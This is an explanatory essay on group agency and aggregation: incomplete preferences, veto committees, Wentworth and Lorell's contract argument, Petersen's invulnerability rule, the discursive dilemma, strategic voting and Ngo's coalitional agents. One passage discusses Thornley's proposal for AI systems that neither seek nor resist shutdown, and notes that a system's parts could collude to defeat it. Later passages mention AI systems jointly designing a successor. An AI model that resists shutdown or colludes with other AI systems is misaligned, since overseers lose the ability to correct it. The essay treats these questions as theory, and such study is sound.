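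We can describe each pizza with two numbers, Gina's utility and Hal's. Plain is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both (1, 1). The committee prefers a pizza that is higher on one number and no lower on the other. The *order dimension* of a pattern of preferences is the smallest number of members that could produce it. Here it is two, because a single member would either rank pepperoni and mushroom or be indifferent between them, and the committee does neither. If a third member insisted on olives, there would be eight possible pizzas and the dimension would be three.

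The dimension doesn't tell us how many people are in the group. If each member can veto a swap, two members with opposite rankings are enough for a committee to refuse every swap among a hundred pizzas. Wentworth argues that committees with such vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. One undecided person could refuse the same swaps, so the refusals don't prove that there is a committee.

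The committee's final pizza depends on the order of the offers. If the committee starts with a plain pizza and the waiter offers pepperoni first, it takes the pepperoni and then turns down mushroom. If he offers mushroom first, it takes the mushroom and then turns down pepperoni. An observer has to know what the committee already has to predict its choice between the two.

### A market of consistent traders

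An outside observer may not be able to see the history that affects a market's choices. Wentworth points out that these choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which prices alone may not reveal. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) gives the example of a market that accepts or refuses the same trade of peppers for mushrooms, depending on which trader owns most of the goods.

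A shopping example shows the same effect more simply. Suppose tea and coffee both cost £1 a packet. Gina always spends three-quarters of her money on tea, and Hal always spends a quarter of his on tea.

| Gina's money | Hal's money | Packets of tea | Packets of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £4 | 7 | 5 |
| £4 | £8 | 5 | 7 |

The prices and the total budget are the same in both rows, so each combination is revealed preferred to the other, even though Gina and Hal are each consistent. If Gina always had two-thirds of the money, the pair would spend 7/12 of their total budget on tea, as a single consistent shopper could.

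Economists call an imaginary shopper whose purchases match those of a whole market a *representative consumer*. In 1953 Terence Gorman showed that for one to exist however income is distributed, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way at any given prices. Gina could spend her first £10 on tea and Hal his first £10 on coffee, as long as both split the rest of their money equally between tea and coffee. Moving a pound from one person to the other would then leave their total purchases unchanged, provided both still had at least £10. The representative consumer is indifferent to such a transfer, even though Gina and Hal both care about it.

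Real people rarely meet this condition, since richer and poorer households tend to spend an extra pound differently. Fixing who owns what isn't enough either, because prices affect what people's property is worth. Suppose Gina harvests 60 packets of tea a year and Hal harvests 60 packets of coffee. Gina drinks tea and coffee in sets of three packets of tea and one of coffee, Hal in sets of one packet of tea and three of coffee, and each wants as many complete sets as possible. A merchant buys and sells both goods at prices that change from year to year.

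| Price of tea and coffee | Gina's sets | Hal's sets | Total tea | Total coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 and £1 | 18 | 10 | 64 | 48 |
| £1 and £3 | 10 | 18 | 48 | 64 |

The pair drinks more tea when tea is expensive, because the high price makes Gina rich and she mostly wants tea. The two harvests are worth £240 in each year, and the combination the pair chose in the other year would have cost only £208. Each year the pair therefore turned down a combination it could have bought with money to spare, so its two choices contradict each other.

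In the first year the merchant gives the pair 4 packets of tea and receives 12 of coffee, and in the second he gives 4 of coffee and receives 12 of tea, for a profit of 8 packets of each. If Gina and Hal had ignored him and traded one for one, each would have had 15 sets a year, or 30 over the two years instead of 28. Wentworth's committee avoids such losses because every member can veto any change to what the group holds, whereas Hal can't veto the price at which Gina deals with the merchant.

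In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the consistency of individuals puts almost no restriction on how a market responds to prices. Take any rule for how the market's net purchases depend on prices, as long as small price changes cause small changes in purchases, doubling every price leaves purchases unchanged, and the market's purchases are worth as much as its sales. Leaving aside prices close to zero, some group of consistent consumers follows that rule exactly, and the group needs no more consumers than there are goods. The theorem concerns what is possible, and a real market whose members have similar tastes and incomes may be much more regular.

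### A contract made before the offers arrive

Wentworth later decided he had missed that a group can be safe from money pumps and still pass up gains that all its members want. In Soares's dialogue, a market faces two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second. But if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off.

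Soares argues that capable agents can often get such gains even when they can't pay each other. Suppose the group will receive one of two offers, each equally likely. Gina gains 2 and Hal loses 1 under offer X, while Hal gains 2 and Gina loses 1 under offer Y.

| Arrangement | Gina | Hal |
|---|---|---|
| X arrives and the pair accepts | +2 | −1 |
| Y arrives and the pair accepts | −1 | +2 |
| Vetoes, so the pair refuses either offer | 0 | 0 |
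| Prior contract to accept whichever arrives | +0.5 on average | +0.5 on average |

Before an offer arrives, both members prefer the contract, because each has an equal chance of gaining 2 or losing 1, for an expected gain of 0.5 (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1). Once the offer arrives, the member who would lose wants to veto it. Under the contract, the pair acts as if it maximised the sum of its members' utilities, since each offer raises that sum by 1.

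*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) turns this into a general argument against stable incomplete preferences. Its example is another shared pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. These moves have the same structure as Gina and Hal's offers. The first leaves John worse off by 1 and David better off by 2. In the second, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If both give up their vetoes, the two moves take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

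The contract has to account for how often each opportunity comes up. Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have mushroom and can get anchovy, and on the rest they have anchovy and can get pepperoni. David would give way three times as often as John, so a simple exchange of vetoes would leave him worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at signing, in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3.

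| Arrangement | Chance of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The last arrangement leaves the chance of anchovy where it was and replaces every mushroom pizza with a pepperoni one, so both men gain.

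The same trick should work whenever a group prefers B to A but can't compare C with either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. They show that preferences without this pattern can be described by a utility function, if we treat any options the group can't compare as ties. A group would therefore keep signing contracts until it had a utility function, unless bargaining broke down. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof.

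### What the contract needs

Gina and Hal must foresee the offers and have suitable beliefs about the odds. If X has probability p, the contract is worth 3p − 1 to Gina and 2 − 3p to Hal, so both gain only if p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range they need a lottery like John and David's. If each thinks the other's favourite offer has an 80% chance, both expect to lose 0.4 and neither will sign. If each thinks their own favourite has an 80% chance, both expect to gain 1.4, and they agree for opposite reasons, like the two duellists.

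The contract must also be enforceable. When X arrives, Hal would rather veto it than lose 1, and if he can, Gina has no reason to accept Y. Writing and policing the contract must cost each of them less than 0.5. Two people can probably manage that for one pair of offers, but it would be much harder in a market with thousands of traders and offers that nobody has thought of yet.

Wentworth and Lorell treat these costs as a business opportunity. If a market has no representative agent, they ask people who study it, "then why ain't you rich yet?" Someone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the gains. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks large gains are unclaimed, but it doesn't show that real markets have become utility maximisers, because finding and enforcing the contracts may cost more than the gains are worth.

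Soares limits the claim similarly. He expects that agents will find a way to take the gains if they are clever enough and value resources enough. But he agrees that many existing systems, such as organs in the body and today's financial markets, are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth and Lorell also admit that their model handles foresight awkwardly, because the members think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. This assumption would suit a firm whose founders write rules for managers who decide one case at a time, but it is odd for a group that writes its own rules.

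Even a good contract doesn't have to create one goal for every occasion. Accepting X always and Y four-fifths of the time would give Gina 0.6 and Hal 0.3 on average. Both gain, but neither this plan nor the equal one is better for both, so they still have to bargain over which to adopt. If they later sign a separate contract about other offers, they might settle on different weights. Soares accepts that the members can't settle such questions from their utility functions alone and also need some view of what is fair.

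### Choosing plans without a complete ranking

The contract argument assumes that a group with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "no preference". An agent may refuse to trade either option for the other, as the pizza committee does, or it may pick one arbitrarily. An agent that picks arbitrarily needs some other protection against bad sequences of trades.

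Thornley considers an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album. The agent may swap the egg for the album, then pay a small fee to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up worse off than it started. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album after the first swap, because paying to get the egg back is worse than having kept the egg, which it already turned down.

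He shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if it knows all the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B, for being worse than A, and left C, which is worse than B. Both B and C would then be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

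Gustafsson objects that, at the second choice, the agent has no reason to follow the policy. The egg without the fee is no longer available, and no remaining option is better than the egg with the fee. His objection rests on the principle, which he defends, that a choice should depend only on what is still ahead. This principle has some force for a person deciding alone. A committee has a more ordinary reason to consider its first decision, because its members may have accepted it only on the understanding that the second would respect it.

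In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a more general rule. The agent compares complete plans for everything it may face, discards any plan that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. If several plans remain acceptable later, it avoids any that were worse than another plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. He calls such an agent *invulnerable*.

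Gina and Hal can apply the rule to X and Y by comparing plans before either offer arrives.

| Plan | Gina's average | Hal's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Accept only X | +1 | −0.5 |
| Accept only Y | −0.5 | +1 |

Each member is better off if the pair accepts both than if it refuses both, so the rule eliminates the plan that the vetoes would have produced. It doesn't rank the other three plans. Members who can walk away would also reject the one-sided plans, but that would not settle the choice between 0.5 each and 0.6 for Gina with 0.3 for Hal. The pair can therefore take the gain that Wentworth and Lorell describe without first agreeing on a complete ranking.

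In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start, and that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't show that the agent preferred it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but on another day it might have gone to the water.

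Both are partly right, and which matters more depends on what we want to predict. While Gina and Hal are under one long contract, we can usually predict what they will do from a single set of weights. But their preferences didn't determine those weights, so we can't use the same weights to predict what they will do under their next contract.

Petersen also considers options that the agent didn't foresee. These can close some of its preference gaps, but not all of them if the options fall into separate families and the agent can compare options only within a family. He shows that at least as many options as there are families then remain open to the agent. This result doesn't easily carry over to a committee with vetoes. The pizza committee can't compare pepperoni with mushroom, but it can compare plain with both, so its options don't form separate families. Most groups have some outcome that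 every member dislikes, which links their options in the same way.

Petersen warns that his results concern one agent with one set of preferences. Members of a group can make deals, and he regards such collusion as the main obstacle to building an agent with gaps in its preferences out of several agents that have none. This matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have these gaps, so that they would neither seek nor resist shutdown. If the parts of a system like this could make deals that removed its gaps, the proposal would fail.

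### A range of weights

Harsanyi's theorem gives the group one weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it assumes that the group and all its members have complete preferences over lotteries. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) drops this assumption. It represents each member by a set of utility functions instead of one. A member finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M only if every function in the set gives L at least as much expected utility. If some functions give L more and others give M more, the member can't rank the two.

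If the group finds L at least as good as M whenever all its members do, then under a technical condition on the members' sets of utility functions, the group also has a set of utility functions. Each function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with no negative weights. If the group only has to be indifferent when all its members are, the sum can include two functions from the same member, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight.

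A group can be less decisive than its members. Suppose Gina and Hal each have one utility function, and their group approves a trade only if it raises the weighted sum of their utilities under at least one weighting the group allows and lowers it under none. The two weights always add up to 1.

| Weights allowed for Gina | Trade worth +2 to one member and −1 to the other | Trade worth +3 to one member and −2 to the other |
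|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 1 | No preference | No preference |
| Everything from 1/3 to 2/3 | Accept | No preference |
| Only 1/2 | Accept | Accept |

The first row is the pizza committee's veto, and the last is an ordinary sum. In the middle row, the group accepts a trade only if one member gains at least twice what the other loses. The contract about X and Y requires nothing more definite than this rule. Accepting both offers is compatible with any weight for Gina between 1/3 and 2/3, so someone who saw the pair accept them still wouldn't know whether the pair would accept a trade of +3 and −2.

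These results rely on shared probabilities. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that when agents form their own beliefs, dropping completeness still leads to a set of expected utilities, but an outcome's value may then depend on the circumstances in which it occurs.

A group can also be more decisive than its members. Suppose Gina can't say whether she wants to move to a house with a garden and a longer commute. She would gain 3 on one way of valuing the garden and the commute, and lose 1 on another. Hal doesn't mind either way. Danan and colleagues allow the group to adopt a valuation in between, such as a gain of 1, and so prefer the move. This doesn't overrule Gina's preference, because she didn't have one, but somebody had to decide which of her valuations to use.

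## What would a group need to form and keep goals of its own?

Most of the rules discussed so far turn members' preferences into choices. To pursue a goal over time, a group also needs opinions. A party that wants to reduce unemployment, for example, needs a view on what causes it. Opinions are logically connected, so a group that settles each question by a separate majority vote can end up contradicting itself.

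Suppose a university committee will give a lecturer tenure, a permanent post, if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher.

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Both, and so tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ed | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Unlike a Condorcet cycle, it can arise among people who have no preference about the result and only want to answer correctly.

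Pettit and Christian List proved a general theorem about such cases in 2002. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out its four conditions on a rule that turns members' answers to connected yes-or-no questions into the group's answers:

1. *Universal domain.* The rule accepts any combination of members' answers, as long as each member's own answers are complete and consistent.
2. *Collective rationality.* The group's answers are always complete and consistent.
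3. *Anonymity.* All members count equally.
4. *Systematicity.* The group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No rule meets all four. Systematicity does much the same work here as independence does in Arrow's theorem.

A group could require more than a simple majority and accept that some questions will go unanswered. With three questions, it might adopt an answer only if more than two-thirds of the members give it. Fewer than a third then disagree with each adopted answer, so at least one member agrees with all the adopted answers. That member's answers are consistent, so the group's are too. But in a committee of three, more than two-thirds means everyone, and Dina, Ed and Fay don't all agree on any of the questions, so they would adopt no answers.

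Majority voting also works if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. List and Pettit doubt that even a panel of experts will reliably fit such an order. They also reject giving some members extra weight, partly because the group would lose information that the others have. That leaves systematicity as the condition to relax.

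### Premises or conclusions

Under a *premise-based procedure*, the committee votes on research and teaching and accepts whatever conclusion follows. The lecturer gets tenure, although two of the three members oppose it. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee votes on tenure directly and turns her down. To be consistent, it must then reject at least one premise, but the vote doesn't determine which. The committee may therefore have no agreed reason to give her.

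The committee could instead choose the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest total changes to members' answers. Here, that produces a three-way tie, because adopting all of Dina's answers, all of Ed's or all of Fay's requires four changes. Answering no to everything requires five.

Premise-based voting can even produce a conclusion that nobody accepts. Suppose the committee adds a third test, administrative work, and each member thinks the lecturer fails just one test, but each has a different test in mind. She passes every test by two votes to one and gets tenure, although all three members think she shouldn't.

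Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle whether people who have debated the premises together should then vote on the premises or on the conclusion. List and Pettit see an advantage in the premise-based procedure, because it makes the group derive its conclusions from reasons as an individual would. This also makes the group easier to predict. If a tenure committee votes on the premises, a lecturer who knows that it accepts her research and teaching can work out that she will get tenure. She couldn't be sure of this if the committee voted only on the conclusion.

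### Checking and correcting

A group can act together without being an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been in danger on a cliff instead. But a company or church has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change.

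A group with goals of its own needs what Pettit calls a *voice*, a source of statements that its members accept as settling what the group thinks and wants. Thomas Hobbes suggested that one spokesperson could be the voice, but the group may then amount to one individual with many helpers. He also thought that a majority could provide the voice, but the discursive dilemma shows that majority votes may give the members contradictory instructions.

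Pettit concludes that the members must construct a voice by checking their judgements against one another and correcting them. He illustrates this with a *straw-vote procedure*:

1. The members vote on a question.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
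5. They discuss the conflict and reject at least one of those votes.

The tenure committee would accept the lecturer's research and then her teaching. The vote against tenure would conflict with those results and trigger a discussion, after which the committee could reverse any of the three. If no one changes their vote, the committee fails as a group agent and may have to dissolve. Some groups might have a subcommittee check for consistency, or have it list the consistent combinations for everyone to choose between. But there are four such combinations, and votes over more than two options can cycle.

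The discussion in the fifth step matters because it stops whoever writes the agenda from automatically deciding the case. If the committee always rejected the latest vote, the lecturer would get tenure when the vote on tenure came last and lose it when that vote came first. Members can instead reopen any earlier vote, although a skilful chair may still influence which one they reconsider.

On Pettit's account, a group does not have to be an agent before it can start correcting itself. Individuals can set up the procedure and follow it, even if reluctantly or only for the wages. The procedure must also be able to continue when particular members leave. Otherwise the consistency may belong to the founders rather than to the group, as with the ice cream firm.

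### Members who vote strategically

Pettit and List are *realists* about group agency. They hold that some groups are agents in their own right and that we can't fully explain what these groups do by looking only at the members. One of their main arguments is that two groups whose members have identical opinions can reach different conclusions if one votes on the premises and the other votes directly on the conclusion.

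Moen replies that this argument assumes honest voting. Suppose the committee votes on premises, and Ed and Fay care mainly about keeping the lecturer from getting tenure. Ed can vote against her research, even though he thinks it is good. His vote and Fay's honest one are enough to deny the lecturer tenure. Fay could get the same result by voting against the lecturer's teaching. The majority's answers are then consistent, so the committee has nothing to correct.

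Suppose instead that Ed and Fay care mainly about the committee's judgements of research and teaching, and the committee votes on the conclusion. Moen argues that they will then vote for tenure, because refusing it would force the committee to reject a premise.

| What Ed and Fay care about | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The tenure decision | Tenure refused | Tenure refused |
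| The judgements on research and teaching | Tenure granted | Tenure granted |

The procedure makes no difference in either row. Moen infers that the members' preferences determine the result and that a group mind adds nothing to the explanation.

The argument is less convincing for the second row. If the committee would respond to a refusal by rejecting both premises, Ed would agree with one of its two judgements whether or not he voted for tenure, so he may have no reason to lie. But the first row is probably more common, because members of a tenure committee usually care who gets tenure.

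Strategic voting removes the committee's inconsistency, and Moen accepts this. The objection is therefore to the idea that the group controls its own opinions. A single set of goals could still predict the group's decisions, but that set may change as soon as Ed retires and someone with other concerns replaces him.

Moen also describes a case in which strategic voting leaves a group with a false belief. A political party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that the cuts won't harm the economy, and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three party members believe the first premise, but two of them oppose the policy and don't know exactly how the others will vote, so they vote against every premise to be safe. As a result, the party officially denies that emissions cause global warming, though all its members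 believe it.

Anyone who took the party's official beliefs at face value would correctly predict its vote on emissions, but might be wrong about everything else that depends on the climate, such as whether the party insures its seaside headquarters against floods. Moen thinks we can understand such a group only by looking at its members' reasons for lying.

Pettit answers Moen only briefly, noting that members remain ultimately in charge of a group agent and that he never suggested they lose their power. On Pettit's view, the group's position still differs from the majority's on at least one question, and members must treat it as the group's position when they act. Moen would answer that a discussion in which members decide what to revise is just bargaining between individuals. Both sides agree that the procedure determines the group's opinions if members care more about voting honestly than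 about any particular result, and Moen accepts that we would then need to treat the group as an agent to explain those opinions. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often people in committees lie, and the arguments on both sides are theoretical.

### Making honesty pay

A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each member does best by reporting her preferences truthfully. Majority voting between two options has this property, since voting for the option she likes less can only help it win. Incentive compatibility is much harder to achieve with more options.

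The main result is the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved independently. It applies to rules that accept any ranking from each member and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one member is a dictator or some member can, in some situation, get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

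For example, the friends who disagreed about their holiday vote first between Amsterdam and Bangkok, then between the winner and Cardiff. Dina prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff.

| Dina's first vote | First winner | Final choice | Dina's ranking of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, her honest choice | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Last |
| Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok | Second |

An outsider who inferred Dina's preferences from her vote would get them wrong. The theorem doesn't mean that every vote rewards lying or that members will know when it does. Franz Dietrich and List extended the result to judgements. For connected questions, any rule that always gives complete and consistent answers and meets some basic conditions is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

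Adding utilities makes the temptation worse, because members can exaggerate. If Gina can report any numbers she likes, she can multiply hers by a thousand and outvote Hal on everything. A fixed scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Gina and Hal score three plans from 0 to 1, and each honestly gives their own plan 1, a compromise 0.7 and the other's plan 0.1. If either or both exaggerate by giving the other two plans 0, the compromise drops from the highest total to the lowest.

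| Reports | Plan with the highest sum | Gina's true utility | Hal's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only Gina exaggerates | Gina's plan | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only Hal exaggerates | Hal's plan | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both exaggerate | Coin toss between their own plans | 0.55 on average | 0.55 on average |

Gina and Hal each do better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, they lose the compromise that they both prefer to a coin toss. Harsanyi's theorem describes what a group should do with its members' utilities once it knows them, but not how the group can learn them.

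Payments can restore honesty if both partners value money equally, so that their utilities can be treated as amounts of money. Each partner pays for the loss that their report imposes on the other. If Gina reported nothing, Hal would get his own plan, worth 1 to him. If both are honest, the compromise gives him 0.7, so she pays 0.3 and keeps 0.4. If she alone exaggerates, he gets 0.1, so she pays 0.9 and keeps 0.1. But the money has to leave the partnership, because if Hal received her payment, he would have a reason to understate how much he likes the compromise. Once both have paid, they keep 0.4 each, less than they would average by tossing a coin between their own plans.

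List and Pettit suggest two other remedies. The first is to match the procedure to what members care about, so that they vote on the conclusion if they care about the conclusion and on the premises if they care about the premises. Moen objects that the members' concerns then still determine the result, and that the method fails when members care about different things. The second is to encourage a culture in which people admire honest voting and disapprove of lying. According to Moen, this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want approval, and get it for honesty. They may not get it when most of the group benefits from the lie. In the party that denied global warming, the two liars were a majority and had no obvious reason to criticise each other.

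### Bargaining over procedures

In response to the problem of honesty, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that members bargain over procedures for making decisions. He calls a group that works this way a *coalitional agent*. Members can't agree in advance on an outcome for every situation, because no group can list all the situations it will face. Agreeing to maximise a weighted sum rewards exaggeration and, as with the division of a cake, may leave one member with nothing.

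Sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose is a procedure of this kind. If Gina cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, she is guaranteed half its value, whatever Hal wants. But she may do better if she knows his tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, she likes both equally, and he wants only chocolate. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Hal takes the first piece, and she gets almost three-quarters of the cake. The method protects people who cut evenly, but cutting evenly isn't always their best choice.

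Ngo lists several other simple procedures. Each removes some of the incentive to lie, though at a cost.

| Procedure | Why lying doesn't help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each member controls one type of decision | Nobody else's report counts | A decision may badly harm members who have no say |
| A random draw picks who decides | The chosen member gets whatever she asks for | The group may miss a good compromise |
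| Members vote between two options | A false vote can only help the worse option | Someone must choose the two options |
| One member chooses who decides | The chooser and the decider each get what they pick | The chooser may always pick an ally |

A group can use different procedures for different questions. Ngo's more ambitious proposal uses a prediction market to form beliefs, an auction to choose plans and a vote to decide values.

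To decide how much ice cream their café should order, Gina and Hal could trade a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Gina still puts the chance of rain at 80% and Hal at 20%, so each expects to gain 30p if she buys the ticket from him for 50p. With only two traders, each might bluff about their forecast to get a better price, but in a larger market the price would serve as the group's probability of rain. Members who predict well gain money and so have more effect on later prices, much as good forecasters gain weight under Critch's rule. Ngo takes Critch's result as some support for using markets.

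A market is less suited to choosing actions. A trader can profit from predicting one part of a complicated plan, but someone who wants the plan to succeed has to coordinate all its parts. In an auction, members bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and receive the reward it earns. If Gina wins with a bid of £250 to extend the opening hours and the plan earns only £100, she loses £150, so she has a reason not to exaggerate how well it will do.

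Somebody still has to decide what counts as a reward. A market can't settle this, because no later event will show whether the café should have valued profit over free evenings. Ngo suggests a *random ballot*, in which each member names a favourite and a draw picks one, with chances proportional to the members' shares of the vote. The group can then judge its plans by how closely the results match the ballot's probabilities.

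Random ballots encourage compromise when members can make deals. For example, the partners who preferred opposite ends of a list of three cities would both do better by agreeing to name Bangkok. But deals also bring back a reason to lie, because a partner who pretends to dislike Bangkok can demand something in return for naming it. Ngo acknowledges that members may start from extreme positions to win concessions.

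Good arguments support parts of this proposal. Members can lie about their utilities, the loser of a coin toss has a reason to back out, and nobody can negotiate over every possible future. But Ngo has no proof for his larger conjecture that ideal bargainers would often converge on something like this combination of market, auction and vote, which would let us read the group's beliefs from the prices and its goals from the vote. He describes the work as tentative.

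An earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, applies the idea to the different goals within a single agent, such as an AI system. It also assumes that these goals act like members of a group, each protecting its own interests, that a desire to make the goals more systematic bargains with them, and that outside pressures affect the bargaining without dominating the agent's behaviour. Ngo says these assumptions are "by no means obvious" and calls the whole picture "speculative and vague".

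### Agents made of agents

It isn't clear whether a group that makes decisions through a market and a ballot is an agent like its members. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a theory that would settle this. He wants a single mathematical description of an agent that applies to a corporation, its departments, and the people in them. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet his requirement, because a contract is a different type of thing from an agent.

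This standard is demanding: a contract can specify which trades Gina and Hal should accept, but it can't join a larger group and negotiate on their behalf unless someone gives it beliefs and goals. Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, such as a corporation trying to make its employees more loyal, or a group becoming more of an agent by making its members less so. Game theory has no ready way to describe these conflicts because it usually treats players, coalitions and games as different kinds of object.

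Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real collective agent from a collection of individuals. A commenter on his essay offers a small model of the problem, in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. In the model, a player or pair of players counts as having an intention only if some beliefs and some utility function would make their choice the single best one available.

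Suppose both players toss their coins. Each toss makes sense for a player who wants to match the other's coin but expects the other to see through any fixed choice. The pair has no such reason to toss. Its joint choice gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, so its expected utility is the average of the four, and the pair could have directly chosen a result at least as good as that average. A pair can therefore lack a clear intention even when both its members have one. If both members choose a fixed side, the pair can have an intention too.

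The same reasoning raises a problem for Ngo's random ballot. A group whose goal is an even chance of Gina's favourite or Hal's has no utility function over the results, like Dai's pair of AIs. Either such groups are not agents in the same sense as members who maximise utility, or the theory needs a wider definition of an agent for both groups and members.

### The case for a single maximiser

Some theorists think that capable groups will merge into one utility maximiser anyway. Suppose two AI systems can agree on any design for a joint successor. They would reject a design if another was better for both, and rejecting such designs means maximising some weighted sum of their utilities, as it did for Treutlein's distant agents. If several outcomes tie, they can toss a coin before building the successor, as Dai's AIs could. If each further gain for one system means a larger loss for the other,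 there is no tie, and they can build a successor that maximises the sum. The argument that groups will write contracts to complete their preferences leads to a similar conclusion.

Ngo replies that this works only under ideal conditions. A successor with equal weights might give all the cake to whichever member is cheaper to supply, so each member would have a reason to misrepresent the costs during negotiations. A member who later learned that it would get nothing would want to leave. Outsiders could also exploit the arrangement. A friend of Gina's might offer the pair cheap cake on condition that Gina eats it, and the successor would then spend Hal's resources on feeding her.

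These replies don't refute the mathematics. The argument for merging describes what members would choose if they knew one another's utilities, could enforce the agreement and shared the same probabilities. Systems that could inspect each other's goals and jointly control their successor might nearly meet these conditions, but a parliament is much further from meeting them. *Coalitional agency* treats the single-goal maximiser as a limiting case, reached when an agent's desire for systematic goals can overpower all its other goals. In that essay Ngo also expects greater intelligence to reveal more bargains from which everyone gains, so the coalition need not disappear as ability increases.

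### What a lasting goal requires

Together, these accounts and those in earlier sections set five requirements for a group that forms goals and keeps them.

| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Settled membership and weights | Coalitional game theory asks who belongs to the group, and Harsanyi's theorem asks how much each member counts |
| Honest reporting | Moen argues that List and Pettit's account depends on it, and every sum of reported utilities does too |
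| A way to repair inconsistency | Pettit's account of how a group constructs its voice |
| Binding commitments | Pettit's account, Ngo's coalitions, and the contracts that complete a group's preferences |
| Rules for unforeseen cases | Pettit's contrast between a company and the strangers on the beach, and Ngo's case for bargaining over procedures |

Pettit thinks that a group with an authorised voice can make commitments more easily than we might expect. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can claim that they misread their own mind or that they changed it. A group can't claim to have misread its mind, because its official statements create its intentions instead of describing existing ones. It can give up the excuse of having changed its mind by making a pledge. If a firm gains enough from other people's trust, what it expects to lose by breaking its word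 can keep it from changing its mind, and courts can enforce many of its promises.

Promises between members are harder to secure, because a member that is about to lose all its power, like the AI that loses a coin toss, has no reputation left to protect. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers a similar problem for an agent that changes over time, whose later versions may want to break commitments that earlier versions made through ignorance. He suggests that the later versions might keep these commitments because an agent that ignores its predecessors' promises can hardly expect its successors to honour its own. He presents this as an idea to investigate, and the incentive probably enforces promises less reliably than a court would.

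Commitment can also conflict with the need for repair. A group has to be free to revise its judgements when they contradict one another, but a pledge is valuable because the group won't revise it. Pettit answers that groups can pledge intentions but not beliefs, since the evidence is outside their control. A government can promise to keep a power station open for ten years, but not to go on believing that the station is safe. If an inspection finds cracks in the reactor, the government needs some rule for deciding whether the promise still applies.

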